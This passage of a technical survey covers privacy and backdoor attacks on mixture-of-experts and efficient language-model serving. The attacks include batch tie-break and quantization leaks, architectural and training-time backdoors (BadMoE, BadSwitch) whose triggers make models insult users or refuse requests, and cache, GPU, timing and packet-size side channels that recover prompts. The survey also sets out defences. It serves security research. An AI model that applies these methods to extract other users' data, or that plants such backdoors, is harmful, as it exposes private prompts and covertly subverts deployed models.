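The attacker needs the model's weights to find blocking sequences and match outputs to routes. This is realistic when a company serves an openly available model, and Yona and colleagues think a slower version could work without them. But the attack also works only if the model uses expert choice across users, which unmodified Mixtral does not.

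Control over the batch is harder to get, because customers do not choose the order of requests. Shuffling each batch would stop the attacker from setting the order, but might only slow the attack. A correct guess would keep its place only some of the time, while a wrong guess would still get the same result every time. Yona and colleagues also suggest randomising the experts' capacity, which would make it harder to leave exactly one free place.

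The third assumption is that the victim's prompt is in the batch with every query the attacker sends. At 100 queries per letter, the prompt would have to appear about 500 times for the attacker to recover a five-letter word. A person normally submits a prompt once, so the closest real case would be an automated program that keeps sending the same text.

The causality problem also limits where the attack could apply, although some solutions to it make users' tokens compete. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) describes systems that rank the current tokens of different sequences against each other. This avoids using future text, but it makes one user's route depend on other users' tokens. In *Route Expert by Sequence, Not by Token*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn that such a ranking could leak information between customers. They rank tokens only within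 one sequence, which also performed better. When they fine-tuned OLMoE, an open model, with an average of eight experts per token, it averaged 31.49 across five tasks with their method, compared with 29.45 with ranking across the batch.

Other designs remove the ranking when the model is in use, so a token no longer competes with other users' tokens. *Expert Threshold Routing* sends a token to an expert if the token's score exceeds a running-average cutoff. *MoMa* (2024) trains an additional small router to predict from a token's own internal values whether the expert would have selected it.

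Other researchers have reintroduced dependence on the batch to make token-choice models faster. During generation, a server has to load the weights of every expert that any token in the batch uses. According to *XShare* (2026), this is 62% of the experts for a batch of 32 and 95% for a batch of 64. *XShare*, *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) and *BASE* (2026) reduce the loading by selecting experts based on the whole batch, so a user's token may go to a different expert because of what other users sent. The tie-break attack does not directly apply, since tokens in these systems do not compete for an expert's last place. But a user's output can still depend on other users' inputs, and anyone who deploys these systems has to consider what it might reveal about those inputs.

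### Backdoors that copy data between users

An attacker who can alter the model before deployment does not need this searching, as Küchler, Petrov and colleagues show in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*. An architectural backdoor is hidden in the list of operations the model performs, rather than in its weights like an ordinary backdoor. The attacker might be an employee, or someone who converts a popular model to another file format and uploads it to a public site. Once the model is deployed, the attacker sends it an ordinary request that contains a secret trigger.

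The backdoor has two parts. The first adds up some of the values that the first attention layer stores for the start of the prompt. If the total matches a constant, which it does when the prompt begins with "@@get", the second part copies data from one position in the batch to another. There are three versions:

- A get attack replaces the attacker's output with the victim's.
- A set attack replaces the victim's output with the attacker's.
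- A steer attack changes the internal values so that the model behaves in a way the attacker chose in advance.

Copying always works once the trigger is active, so Küchler and colleagues did not measure success rates for the get and set attacks. These attacks can recover only the victim's output, but steering can expose the prompt too by making the model repeat it before answering. With the best choice of layer, Gemma-2B, Qwen2-VL-2B and Apertus-8B repeated the prompt in 93%, 100% and 99% of tests, compared with 5% to 8% without steering. Steering also made all three models refuse ordinary requests in essentially every test. The results depended heavily on the layer, with refusals on Gemma ranging from 9% to 100%, but an attacker can try every layer before releasing the model.

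Testing is unlikely to reveal such a backdoor, because the model behaves normally without the trigger. Finding it by inspection is not much easier, because the get and set attacks together add 19 operations to the more than 4,000 in Gemma-2B, and 8 kilobytes to a file of 5.7 gigabytes.

The attacker cannot choose who shares the batch, so it is hard to target a particular person. The published code for the get attack checks for the trigger at the first position in the batch and copies from the second. Shuffling the batches would often defeat this version, though an attacker could add operations that check the other positions.

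### Proving that a batch keeps its users apart

Küchler and colleagues use a form of information-flow control to prove non-interference before deployment. Their check follows each user's label through the model's operations and looks for any output that another user's data could have influenced.

Tracking every user who might have influenced every number would take a lot of memory. The check instead stores only the smallest and largest user labels for each number. A number from user 3 starts as (3, 3), and a model weight starts as (+∞, −∞), which means that it belongs to no user. When an operation combines two numbers labelled (a, b) and (c, d), the result gets

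(min(a, c), max(b, d)).

Multiplying a value from user 3 by a weight leaves it labelled (3, 3). Adding a value from user 5 changes the labels to (3, 5), which shows that data from at least two users has mixed. Further operations can only lower the minimum or raise the maximum, so the two labels stay different. They are therefore enough to detect mixing, but they don't identify every user involved.

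Each type of operation has its own rule for labels. Adding two tables combines the labels of matching entries, while reshaping a table moves the labels along with the data. Matrix multiplication combines the labels of all the numbers that contribute to an entry. Labels also carry over from data that only influences a choice, such as which of two values to copy. The model passes the check if every number in a user's output carries only that user's label or none. The get attack fails the check because the victim's data can reach the attacker's output, even if the trigger never appears during the check. An expert-choice layer should also fail, since each expert's selection depends on tokens from the whole batch.

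Küchler and colleagues applied the check to 1,680 model files from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. It proved 361 safe and found flows between users in 269. It gave no verdict on the other 1,050, which can happen if, for example, a table's size is not fixed or the check has no rule for one of the model's operations. No model took more than 30 minutes.

A pass proves non-interference for the list of operations in the file, at the input size checked. There could be a backdoor that activates only at another size, so an operator has to check every size the service will use. The proof also assumes that the server assembles batches correctly, that the compiler translates the file faithfully, and that the software handling stored data keeps users' data separate. It does not cover timing. A failure shows that data could flow between users, but not that anyone can extract useful information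 from it.

### Leaks in models nobody altered

The 269 leaking models did not contain backdoors. In all of them, the flow came from dynamic quantization, a common way to speed up a network by rounding its internal values to a small set of numbers. An 8-bit version has 256 levels, and sets the distance between them to

α = (largest value − smallest value)/255.

If the program bases its rounding on the largest and smallest values in the whole batch, one user's data affects how it rounds everyone else's. Suppose the attacker's values range from −1 to 1. When they are processed alone, the spacing between rounded values is about 0.0078, and 0.3 becomes 0.298. If the victim's values extend the range to 4, the spacing rises to about 0.0196 and 0.3 becomes 0.294, which slightly changes the attacker's output.

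*Quantamination* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that uses this leak, which Küchler and colleagues had thought might be difficult to exploit. The attack needs neither experts nor an altered model. The attacker's request runs in the same batch as the victim's, and the attacker records the log probability of the most likely token in each of their outputs. The attacker then runs a local copy of the model and tries different tokens in the victim's place, starting with the most likely, until the result matches the recorded one to within 10⁻⁶. The victim's request has to run only once, which removes one of the least realistic assumptions of the tie-break attack.

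In the sequences it finished within four hours, the attack correctly identified 99.6% to 100% of the tokens on three small models with 1 million to 135 million parameters. On Wikipedia text, it finished 96 of 100 sequences with Pythia-70M and 88 with SmolLM2-135M, using about 1,340 and 990 tries per token, respectively. It finished only 12 with TinyStories-1M, which was trained on children's stories and predicted Wikipedia text poorly.

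Each test batch contained only the attacker and the victim. Foerster and colleagues argue that in a larger batch, the attacker could fill all the other places with copies of one request, but this again requires considerable control. The attack also targets the text the model is writing for the victim, and uses the tokens recovered so far as context for recovering the next one. In the tests, recovery started with the first token of the sequence, but in a real conversation the output would also depend on a prompt that the attacker does not know.

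Noise may be a greater obstacle. Foerster and colleagues sent the same prompt to a commercial Llama service 20 times with randomness nominally switched off, and the log probabilities still varied noticeably. This variation could hide the tiny differences the attack has to detect.

An operator can eliminate this leak by calculating a separate spacing for each token. Many serving programs already do this because it is more accurate and often faster. Foerster and colleagues found that using one spacing for the whole batch was still the default in one mode of vLLM and in tools from ONNX Runtime and PyTorch, and was an option in SGLang.

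### Checking ownership while the model runs

A correct model can still leak if the software around it fails, and the check on the model's file cannot detect such a failure. In *Here is a GIFT*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) exploited a known flaw in an older version of vLLM to replace the function that finds each user's stored data with one that always returned the first user's. Two users then introduced themselves as Alice and Bob, and both received a reply addressed to Alice.

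The GIFT system tracks which user owns each section of GPU memory while the service runs. A small trusted program starts every GPU operation and refuses any that would combine data from different users. GIFT encrypts each user's data with a separate key before the serving software receives it, so a compromised server has access only to encrypted text. The rules for the operations come from an analysis done in advance, which still requires some manual work. GIFT reduced throughput by at most about 5%. A version that also protects data from the company running the computer reduced throughput by up to 10.7%, with the largest loss during speculative decoding.

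GIFT covers batching and storage, which the check on the file cannot verify, but it also does not cover timing. Shi and colleagues list only models without experts as supported. GIFT requires each piece of private data to have one owner. An operation that ranks tokens or calculates a rounding scale across users would break this rule, so an operator would have to replace that operation before GIFT could run the model.

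## Learning about an input from the traces of its route

An attacker can also learn about an input without changing it, by measuring side channels such as timing, memory use and network traffic. In several of the attacks below, the attacker practices on similar requests and then needs to observe the target request only once, unlike in the tie-break attack. How much the attacker learns depends on how much the route reveals about the text and how much of the route the attacker can see.

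### How much a route can reveal

If an MoE layer uses four of its 32 experts for each token, there are 35,960 possible selections, so an observer who learns the router's selection gains at most log₂ 35,960, or about 15.1 bits. Mixtral's layers use two of eight experts, which allows only 28 selections, or about 4.8 bits. Picking out one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 15 bits if all tokens are equally likely. A single layer with 32 experts could therefore be enough to identify the token in principle, while an observer of Mixtral would need the selections from at least four layers.

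These figures are upper bounds, reached only if the router makes every selection equally often. If one of Mixtral's 28 expert pairs received half of all tokens and the other 27 shared the rest equally, a selection would reveal about 3.4 bits on average instead of 4.8. The bits from different layers also overlap. If a token's experts in one layer always determined its experts in the next, observing the second layer would add no information. The values that reach a router also depend on the earlier text, so part of what a selection reveals is about that text rather than the current token.

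For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with 24 layers of 32 experts, the simple bound is 24 × 15.1, or about 363 bits per token. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, counted how often each selection occurred and lowered this to 206 bits. That is still an upper bound, because it adds up the bits from each layer as if the layers shared no information. The model's vocabulary has 201,088 tokens, so identifying one takes at most 17.6 bits. An observer could therefore miss much of the trace and still recover the text, but only an experiment can show how much of the trace is useful.

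### Reconstructing the text

Nuriyev and Kulp ran gpt-oss-20b on 100 million tokens of web text, cut into passages of 32 tokens. They recorded which four experts each layer selected for each token, but not the experts' weights or order. They then trained two networks to reconstruct the text from these selections. A small network that processed each token separately identified the right one 63.1% of the time. A transformer that processed all 32 tokens of a passage together reached 91.2% on 10 million tokens that it had not seen in training, or about three errors per passage. The transformer can use neighbouring words to narrow down what each token could be.

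Each passage began with no earlier context, so the transformer received the selections for all the text that could have influenced the routing. In a long conversation, an attacker might miss the selections for much of that text. Nuriyev and Kulp have not systematically tested longer sequences, or whether a decoder trained on one model works on another. The average accuracy is also a poor guide to how well the attack would recover a password, because the surrounding sentence does not help to predict it.

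To imitate imperfect measurements, Nuriyev and Kulp replaced some of the recorded experts with random ones. Accuracy fell as they replaced more, but the decoder still recovered part of the text. They did not measure accuracy with missing layers, which would have required training new decoders. But they found that the selections in the first seven layers share much of their information, while those around layer 11 share less with the rest, so an observer who misses one early layer may lose little.

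The experiment assumes the attacker already has the selections and a training set of text paired with its selections. When several organisations each host part of a model, a dishonest host sees some of the selections directly. An operator might also log them while measuring how evenly the experts share the work. Nuriyev and Kulp recommend protecting such records as carefully as the text itself.

### Reading the selections from shared hardware

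*MoEcho*, by Ding, Xu and colleagues, obtains the expert selections from outside the model. It distinguishes the expert load, the number of prompt tokens that each expert processes during prefill, from the expert sequence, the set of experts that run for each generated token. The load does not show which experts processed each prompt token.

On an ordinary processor (CPU), the attacker measures the load by competing with the model for the processor's caches, the small, fast memories next to each core. The attacker keeps loading dummy data and instructions, and the time this takes rises and falls as each expert starts and finishes. An expert with more tokens runs for longer. For the expert sequence, the attack has three steps:

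1. The attacker asks the operating system to move the first memory page of every expert out of main memory.
2. The victim's model generates one token, which brings back the pages of the experts it uses.
3. The attacker reads every page and times it. The pages that load quickly belong to the experts that ran.

On a GPU, an attacker can work out each expert's load from performance counters, which show how many threads it uses. To find the sequence of experts, the attacker uses the table in which the GPU keeps recently used memory addresses. The attacker fills the table with other addresses, waits for one token, and then times an access to each expert's memory. Neighbouring experts share entries in this table, so if experts 60 and 62 run, expert 61 can appear to have run too.

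The table gives the accuracy of these measurements on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which uses six of 64 experts in each MoE layer.

| Hardware | Signal | What it reveals | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | Competition for caches | Expert load | Correlation of 0.901 |
| CPU | Time to reload memory pages | Expert sequence | 99.2% of experts |
| GPU | Performance counters | Expert load | Correlation of 0.993 |
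| GPU | Time to reload address entries | Expert sequence | 94.3% of experts |

The attacker needs a program on the same machine, such as malware on a personal computer or another customer's virtual machine on a cloud server. For the CPU measurements, the program must run on the same core as the model. On the GPU, it needs access to the performance counters, which did not require administrator rights on the test system. In both cases, it must also share the model's software library with the victim. A cloud provider could remove some of these conditions by giving each customer separate memory and blocking the counters.

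Ding and colleagues used the measurements for two attacks on text. The first uses the expert load to infer a detail of the prompt, such as which of 116 illnesses a patient has. When the prompt followed a known form of about 50 tokens, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time on both CPU and GPU. The paper's summary gives this figure, but accuracy fell to 56.5% with free text of about the same length, even when the attacker had the exact load. Guessing would be right about 0.9% of the time.

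The other attack reconstructs the model's answer from the expert sequence. It recovered 93.6% of tokens from the exact sequence, 92.8% from the CPU measurements and 82.5% from the GPU measurements. Many of the errors preserved the meaning, such as "home" for "house". But the attacker had trained the decoder on answers from the same collection. A decoder trained only on medical answers recovered 67.8% of the tokens in the general collection, and training on all three collections raised this to 92.6%. Recording the expert selections for that training took 193 hours of computation, but the attacker has to do this only once per model.

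Ding and colleagues also describe two attacks on images, but tested them only with the exact expert load, not with measurements from the hardware. The first infers features of a face and averaged 85% accuracy across 40 yes-or-no attributes. Some of these attributes, such as baldness, are rare, so an attacker who always answered "no" would also often be right. The result for identity is more informative, because the attack picked the right person out of 300 in 25% of cases, compared with 0.3% by chance. The second attack fills in the hidden part of a masked photograph, and the result resembled the original more closely when the attacker had the expert load.

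The number of experts affects how much leaks. TinyMixtral, a small model with four experts per layer, revealed the illness in free text only 9.5% of the time. Choosing two of four experts allows six selections per layer, or 2.6 bits, while choosing six of 64 allows about 75 million, or 26 bits. The models differ in other ways too, but the result fits the bound. It means the current preference for many small experts makes routes more revealing.

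Other activity on the machine makes the measurements less accurate. When three other users ran the same model, the share of experts that Ding and colleagues identified correctly fell from 99.2% to 81.4% on the CPU and from 94.3% to 68.3% on the GPU. They did not report how much text an attacker could reconstruct at those levels of accuracy. Batching would probably make the attack even harder, because an observer who sees only which experts ran cannot tell whose token used them.

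Ding and colleagues discuss, but do not test, possible defences such as restricting the performance counters and precise timers, running the experts in random order, and adding noise to the router. They warn that noise could send tokens to unsuitable experts. They reported the weakness to the open-source community, including Hugging Face, and the hardware flaws to manufacturers, including Nvidia, but do not describe any response.

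An attacker with physical access may not need the route to recover an input. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) reports recovering prompts from a device running a language model by using the device's electromagnetic signals to predict the model's internal values. The recovered prompts had an average similarity of 0.82 to the originals, where 1 is a perfect match. Each example prompt listed in the paper asked the model to say "hello" and one other word, so a recovered prompt could score well even if it missed the only word that varied. Because this attack relies on predicting internal values, hiding the choice of experts would not stop it.

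### Packet sizes under speculative decoding

An observer elsewhere on the network can see when data arrives and how much, but not which experts run. Chat services usually stream an answer, sending each piece of text as soon as the model generates it. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, hides the content of each packet but adds only a roughly constant number of bytes, so the packet's size still shows the length of the text inside. An internet provider, a compromised router or another user of the same wireless network could record these sizes.

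Speculative decoding makes packet sizes depend on the route, because each check by the large model produces several tokens if the draft was good and only one if it was poor. In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) found that the resulting sequence of token counts, such as 1, 4, 2, 1, can identify a question. Their attacker sends 50 medical questions to the service many times and trains a classifier on the packet sizes. The attacker then records a victim's encrypted answer and finds the question whose packet sizes match it best.

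At a low temperature, which makes answers vary little, the attack identified the question in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the drafting method. Guessing would identify it in 2%. At a higher temperature, accuracy fell to 24% for EAGLE but stayed at 99.6% for REST, which drafts by copying from stored text. When victims rephrased the questions, accuracy was at most 19% to 40%. The high figures therefore apply to a service with a small set of known questions, and an attacker would learn much less about an open conversation.

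Wei and colleagues also ran the attack over the internet, with a server more than 1,500 miles away, and compared it with a classifier that used packet arrival times instead of sizes. Sizes gave 77.6% accuracy and times gave 14.4%. Under simulated heavy load, accuracy with times fell to 6.4%, while they report an unchanged 77.6% with sizes. This advantage may be somewhat overstated, because their attack treats packets that arrive within 55 milliseconds of each other as one, so irregular delays could still disturb it.

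They then tested three defences at a temperature of 0.8. The next table gives the attack's accuracy on known questions. LADE drafts from phrases the model has produced before, and BiLD drafts with a small model.

| Defence | LADE | REST | BiLD | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 100% | 49% | None |
| Up to 48 random bytes of padding | About 2% | 27% | About 2% | 5 to 8 times as much text data |
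| Sending the tokens of 20 checks together | 9% | 52% | 11% | Text appears a twentieth as often |
| Padding every packet to 1,024 bytes | 2% | 2% | 2% | 230 times as much text data |

Only the fixed size hides the pattern completely. The factor of 230 overstates how much extra data this sends, because it counts only the text and not the formatting around it. Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, found that Anthropic's service wrapped each token in about 150 bytes of formatting. A one-token packet of that size would grow about eightfold, to a little over a kilobyte, which is small compared with most web traffic.

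Padding each token to the same length would not be enough, because a packet with four padded tokens is still larger than a packet with one. Wei and colleagues report that their attack kept more than 50% accuracy against this defence. An earlier attack by Weiss and colleagues used packet sizes to work out the length of each token and guess the words, but according to Carlini and Nasr, all the affected services closed that leak.

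An ordinary customer can use the same pattern to extract the text that REST drafts from. If several tokens arrive from one check, the accepted sequence must occur in that text. Wei and colleagues extracted about 200,000 different sequences in three hours by asking the model to continue phrases they had already recovered. Their test used a public collection of conversations, but an operator might use customers' conversations to make drafting more accurate. Padding does not help because the attacker receives the response, so Wei and colleagues advise drafting only from public or anonymised text.

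### Timing over the network

Carlini and Nasr measured only the delays between packets in their first tests. They tested five methods of speeding up generation, including speculative decoding, on open-source systems and could almost always tell which of two known prompts a user had sent. They then simulated conversations that asked for either medical advice or programming help. After several exchanges, they identified the topic with 89.5% to 99.8% accuracy, depending on the generation method.

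To find out whether commercial services had similar leaks, Carlini and Nasr compared response times for easy requests, such as counting to 100, and hard ones, such as writing a program. OpenAI's first GPT-4 model answered both at the same speed, but the April 2024 version answered easy requests twice as fast as hard ones. For GPT-3.5, the attack distinguished requests for 50 random numbers from requests for the first 50 numbers with 94.7% accuracy. For Claude 3 Opus, accuracy was at first 60%, because the service sometimes put several tokens in one packet. Carlini and Nasr estimated the number of tokens in each packet from its size, corrected the timing, and reached 100%. Grouping tokens irregularly is therefore a weak defence if packet sizes remain visible.

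The attack was less precise on the ChatGPT website, where it used both times and sizes. It distinguished medical from programming questions with 79% accuracy for GPT-4 and 82% for GPT-4o. About half of the time, it identified which of ten languages an answer was in. The attacker's training data can also go out of date. After a month, accuracy on GPT-3.5 suddenly dropped to chance, probably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model. Accuracy on the Claude models hardly changed.

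An attacker who can add text to the victim's prompt and make the victim's system send it repeatedly can learn more. The attacker could be a company whose application sends private text from a user's device to another company's model, and which can time the responses but not read them. Each added text gives a new measurement of the same secret, and the attacker combines the measurements. Carlini and Nasr recovered phone and credit card numbers this way from open-source systems, though they describe the attack's assumptions as strong.

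They told OpenAI about the attack in January 2024 and Anthropic in April 2024, and propose defences that they say can prevent it completely. Wei and colleagues discuss one general remedy but did not test it. The server sends tokens at a steady pace and holds back any surplus from a successful draft. If it sends one token per check, an observer learns nothing about the drafts from the pace, but the user receives text no faster than without speculative decoding. A faster pace keeps some of the benefit, but the server runs out of held-back tokens after a series of poor drafts, and the resulting pause is visible.

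### The length of an answer

Even when a service sends the whole answer at once, the response time reveals roughly how many tokens the model generated. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024), in *Time Will Tell*, used this count to find out which language a user was translating into. If each token takes 20 milliseconds, a 300-byte answer that takes 1.5 seconds has 75 tokens, averaging four bytes each. If the same-sized answer takes 3 seconds, it has 150 tokens averaging two bytes each, which suggests a language with fewer whole words in the model's vocabulary.

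The attack identified the language from 50 translations by the same user, with an average precision of 76% to 83% on three open models. The client and server were in different American states. The model processed one request at a time, which makes timing much less noisy than on a busy server.

Zhang and colleagues also attacked services that sort a text into one of two classes and explain the decision. Models tend to write longer explanations for one class than for the other. On GPT-4o, the attack inferred the class from the response time with 74.7% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The prompt favoured the attacker because its example explanations were also longer for the class that the model tends to explain at greater length. With examples of equal length, accuracy was only 63% to 67% on Gemma2-9B, a smaller open model, even with an exact token count.

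The operator can hide the language by delaying every answer to match the slowest language. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this would increase average response time by 93% for Tower, a model whose vocabulary suits Korean poorly, but by only about 13% for the two models with more balanced vocabularies. The operator would also have to pad the text, by 67% for Tower and 108% for the other two. For classification, they asked the models for an explanation of exactly 60 words, though an instruction does not enforce a length as padding does. This reduced the attack's accuracy on GPT-4o from 88.2% to 61.9% when the attacker knew the exact token count, but left it at about 80% on Gemma2-9B.

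### Picking out a sensitive topic

An internet provider or government may want to find the few users who discuss a particular topic. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether classifiers could do this for 28 commercial models, using 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and 11,716 unrelated questions. The classifiers used packet sizes and arrival times without separating their causes, so the results are not specific to input-dependent computation. For 17 models, they estimate that an attacker could find 5% to 20% of the relevant conversations with no false alarms, even if only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic.

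That estimate goes beyond what the experiment could measure. Of 100,000 ordinary conversations, ten would be about money laundering. An attacker who finds 10% of those gets one correct alarm, so a single false alarm would make half of the alarms wrong. A test with fewer than 12,000 ordinary questions cannot show that the rate of false alarms is below one in 100,000. The classifiers clearly separate this topic from general questions, but an attacker would also have to separate it from related ones, such as questions about tax law.

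McDonald and Bar Or tested random padding, sending tokens in groups, and adding extra packets. Each made the attack less effective, but none stopped it. The researchers also worked with providers to introduce initial countermeasures. Models from Google and Amazon were already harder to attack, possibly because their services send more tokens at a time. *NetEcho* (2025) explains that grouping gives only partial protection because an observer can estimate how many tokens each packet contains if the model generates them at a steady rate.

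### Caches that users share

A server can also skip work by reusing results from someone else's earlier prompt. When a model processes a prompt, it stores internal values for each token. With prefix caching, the server reuses those values if a later prompt begins with the same text, and processes only the rest. The first word of the answer then appears sooner. An attacker who is an ordinary customer of the same server can therefore test a guess at the beginning of another user's prompt by sending it and timing the first word of the answer.

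The attacker can guess the text one token at a time, because each correct token lets the server skip a little more computation. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, finding a ten-token text takes at most 320,000 guesses, compared with 32,000¹⁰ for guessing it all at once. The attacker's own guesses also enter the cache, so repeating one to get a more reliable measurement would produce a hit whether or not the victim had sent that text. If the server caches text only in larger blocks, the attacker has to guess a whole block before seeing any difference.

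Song and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Zhang and colleagues, used this method to recover system prompts and to identify which known documents a service had retrieved. They also attacked semantic caches, which reuse work when a new prompt is similar in meaning to an old one. An attacker targeting such a cache does not have to match the victim's wording, but learns only what the prompt was about.

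As Zhang and colleagues point out, an operator can turn such optimisations off. Keeping a separate cache for each customer would stop customers from detecting each other's text and still speed up a customer's own repeated prompts. However, the server would have to process text that many customers share separately for each of them. If every request starts with the same 2,000-token system prompt and adds a 50-token question, a shared cache lets the server process only the 50 new tokens, while separate caches make it process all 2,050 for each customer's first request. Sharing only the system prompt would avoid most of this extra processing, but would leave that prompt open to guessing.

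## Routes planted during training

An attacker who can alter a model before deployment can prepare a harmful route and train the model to use it only when an input contains a trigger, such as an odd pair of words. The attacker then does not have to search for inputs that the model's gates already handle badly. After deployment, anyone who knows the trigger can add it to a request without seeing the weights or measuring anything.

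### Training little-used experts

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *BADMOE*, plant such a backdoor in mixture-of-experts language models. Their attacker downloads an open model, alters it and publishes the result as an improved version. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker runs the model on 200 ordinary examples of a task, such as sorting news articles by topic, and counts how often one layer's router selects each expert. The two least-used experts become the targets.
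2. With all weights fixed, the attacker uses the gradient to search for two tokens that the router sends to those experts. The search also favours tokens that look natural to another language model. If no pair works, the attacker tries the next-least-used experts.
3. The attacker inserts the two tokens into 1% of the training examples, replaces the answers to those examples with the desired output, and trains the two experts and the model's attention modules. The router's weights do not change.

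Suppose this training changes the output of target expert i by Δᵢ. For a given routing decision, the layer's output then changes by Σᵢ αᵢΔᵢ, where αᵢ is the router's weight for expert i and the sum covers the target experts the router selected. If each Δᵢ has norm at most Γ, the norm of the total change is at most Γ times the combined weight of those experts. The altered experts have no direct effect on tokens routed only to other experts. If the router gives the altered experts 60% of the weight for a trigger token, they can change the layer's output by up to 0.6Γ.

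The table gives the share of triggered inputs that produced the attacker's output, averaged over three training runs. The figures in brackets are for a backdoor that Wang and colleagues trained into the same experts, using the word "OpenAI" as a fixed trigger.

| Task | Mixtral-8×7B | OLMoE | DeepSeek-MoE-16B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of short film reviews (SST-2) | 99.8% (100.0%) | 99.8% (99.8%) | 100.0% (100.0%) |
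| Sentiment of long film reviews (IMDB) | 98.3% (100.0%) | 99.6% (97.1%) | 99.9% (99.9%) |
| Topic of news articles (AGNews) | 99.6% (93.3%) | 100.0% (99.7%) | 99.2% (91.1%) |
| Emotion in tweets | 61.6% (58.9%) | 76.3% (53.4%) | 92.6% (85.9%) |
| Insulting the user | 97.8% (96.0%) | 100.0% (94.8%) | 98.8% (90.8%) |
| Refusing a request | 99.7% (90.2%) | 99.3% (97.3%) | 99.7% (97.5%) |

In the four classification tasks, poisoning lowered accuracy on clean inputs by at most 0.7 percentage points compared with fine-tuning on the same data without the poisoned examples. A trigger chosen for its route therefore works well, but often not much better than an ordinary word.

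BadMoE's advantage is larger when the operator filters the input. ONION, a defence that deletes words which make a text look unnatural, reduced the fixed trigger's success on Mixtral's insult task from 96.5% to 46.5%, but BadMoE's only from 100% to 96%. Another experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that this resistance has little to do with hiding the backdoor in a few experts. ONION reduced the optimised trigger's success by 1 point when they trained only the two target experts and by 3 points when they trained all the experts. For another fixed trigger, "Bad Magic", the reductions were 62 and 60 points.

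BadMoE also survived several defences that alter the model. The insult trigger still worked 98.5% of the time after a standard round of fine-tuning on clean data, and 92.5% of the time after three passes through 4,000 clean examples. It worked 85.5% of the time after the model's weights were pruned, and 99% after they were stored with less precision. It worked 81.5% of the time after CROW, a defence that trains the model to keep its internal values consistent from layer to layer. Wang and colleagues suggest that the backdoor persists because little-used experts receive fewer updates during clean training.

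### Tying a trigger to sensitive experts

*Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes BadSwitch, an attack that chooses experts by how strongly they respond to poisoned training. The attacker first trains the model with a temporary trigger, such as a Cyrillic "о" in place of the Latin letter, and records each expert's gradients on clean and triggered examples. An expert scores highly if its average gradients differ greatly between the two. During the same training, the attacker learns a new trigger and converts it into three tokens. In a second round, the model sends triggered examples only to the highest-scoring experts in each layer, while clean examples can still use all experts. BadSwitch poisons half of the training examples, compared with 1% for BadMoE.

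The next table gives accuracy without a backdoor and with one, followed by the trigger's success rate.

| Model | SST-2, clean accuracy | SST-2, attack success | AGNews, clean accuracy | AGNews, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch Transformer | 86.3% → 86.8% | 90.4% | 88.3% → 91.5% | 99.5% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 95.0% → 93.6% | 98.9% | 88.9% → 75.0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 71.7% → 94.6% | 100% | 63.6% → 54.2% | 100% |

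The backdoor is less stealthy than BadMoE on AGNews, where two of the models lost 9 and 14 percentage points. On Switch Transformer, the attack still succeeded 79.2% of the time on SST-2 and 94.1% on AGNews against the ONION defense. With part of the model retrained on clean data, the success rates were 74.6% and 92.6%, respectively.

It is less clear that the choice of experts causes the success. Zhao and colleagues also tested a version that let triggered examples use all eight experts in each Switch Transformer layer. On SST-2, this version had 87.0% success and 88.9% clean accuracy, compared with 90.4% and 86.8% for the version restricted to three experts. Restricting the examples to randomly chosen experts reduced success to 42% and 53%, so a poor restriction is less effective than none.

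The restriction also has to remain in place after deployment. The model must detect the trigger and limit which experts the router can select, and an attacker who only publishes weights cannot add that mechanism. When Wang and colleagues retested BadSwitch on their three models with the ordinary router, its success rate never exceeded 16%. BadMoE does not need the restriction because it finds tokens that the existing router already sends to the target experts.

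### Why ordinary tests miss the backdoor

One of the altered experts in OLMoE processes 0.3% of the tokens in clean text. On a benchmark of 100,000 tokens, an expert used at that rate would process only 300 in its layer, and each of those would also go to seven other experts. Even if its output were poor every time, the average score would hardly change. The benchmark is also very unlikely to contain the trigger, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion ordered pairs. Wang and colleagues ran their three altered models on 2,464 texts without triggers, and only one output from one model began with the insult.

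Frequently used experts can also hide the behaviour. Mixtral's two altered experts each process about a fifth of ordinary tokens, not far below the 25% they would get under even routing. In another test, Wang and colleagues trained a backdoor into the two OLMoE experts that were most active when the model summarised conversations, although those experts were less active on the backdoor's task. Summary quality did not fall, and the trigger worked in 499 of 500 tests.

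Forcing clean inputs through the altered experts produced the insult in none of 200 tests, but replacing those experts with their original versions stopped it in all 200 triggered tests. The trigger therefore has to bring the right internal values to the right experts. Choosing little-used experts mainly limits side effects on clean inputs, and that benefit was small, because accuracy on those inputs was about the same when Wang and colleagues chose experts at random or chose the most used ones.

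A backdoor for early-exit networks can escape detection even if the network is tested with the trigger before the exits are added. In *Mind Your Heart* (2022), the attacker poisons the early layers of an ordinary network but keeps the trigger from changing its final output. The trigger changes the answer only after the victim adds early exits, which read the poisoned layers directly. *Mind Your Heart* argues that the backdoor should survive even if the victim trains new exits, because the poisoned layers make triggered inputs resemble the attacker's chosen class.

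### Whether expert use reveals it

Counting how often each expert runs is a poor way to find BadMoE. When Wang and colleagues added the trigger to each of 800 film-review sentences, the target experts were still less active than the median expert. The trigger adds only two tokens to each text, and an operator would normally see it in a far smaller share of texts. On OLMoE, the trigger raised one expert's share of tokens from 1.87% to 7.80%. If one request in a hundred contained the trigger, the average share would be about 1.93%, an increase that ordinary changes in traffic could easily hide.

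Examining each request separately avoids this averaging but also worked poorly. On Mixtral, a combined measure of routing and expert output ranked a triggered text above a clean one only 57.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wang and colleagues did not run this test on OLMoE, where the trigger changes the use of one expert much more than it does in Mixtral.

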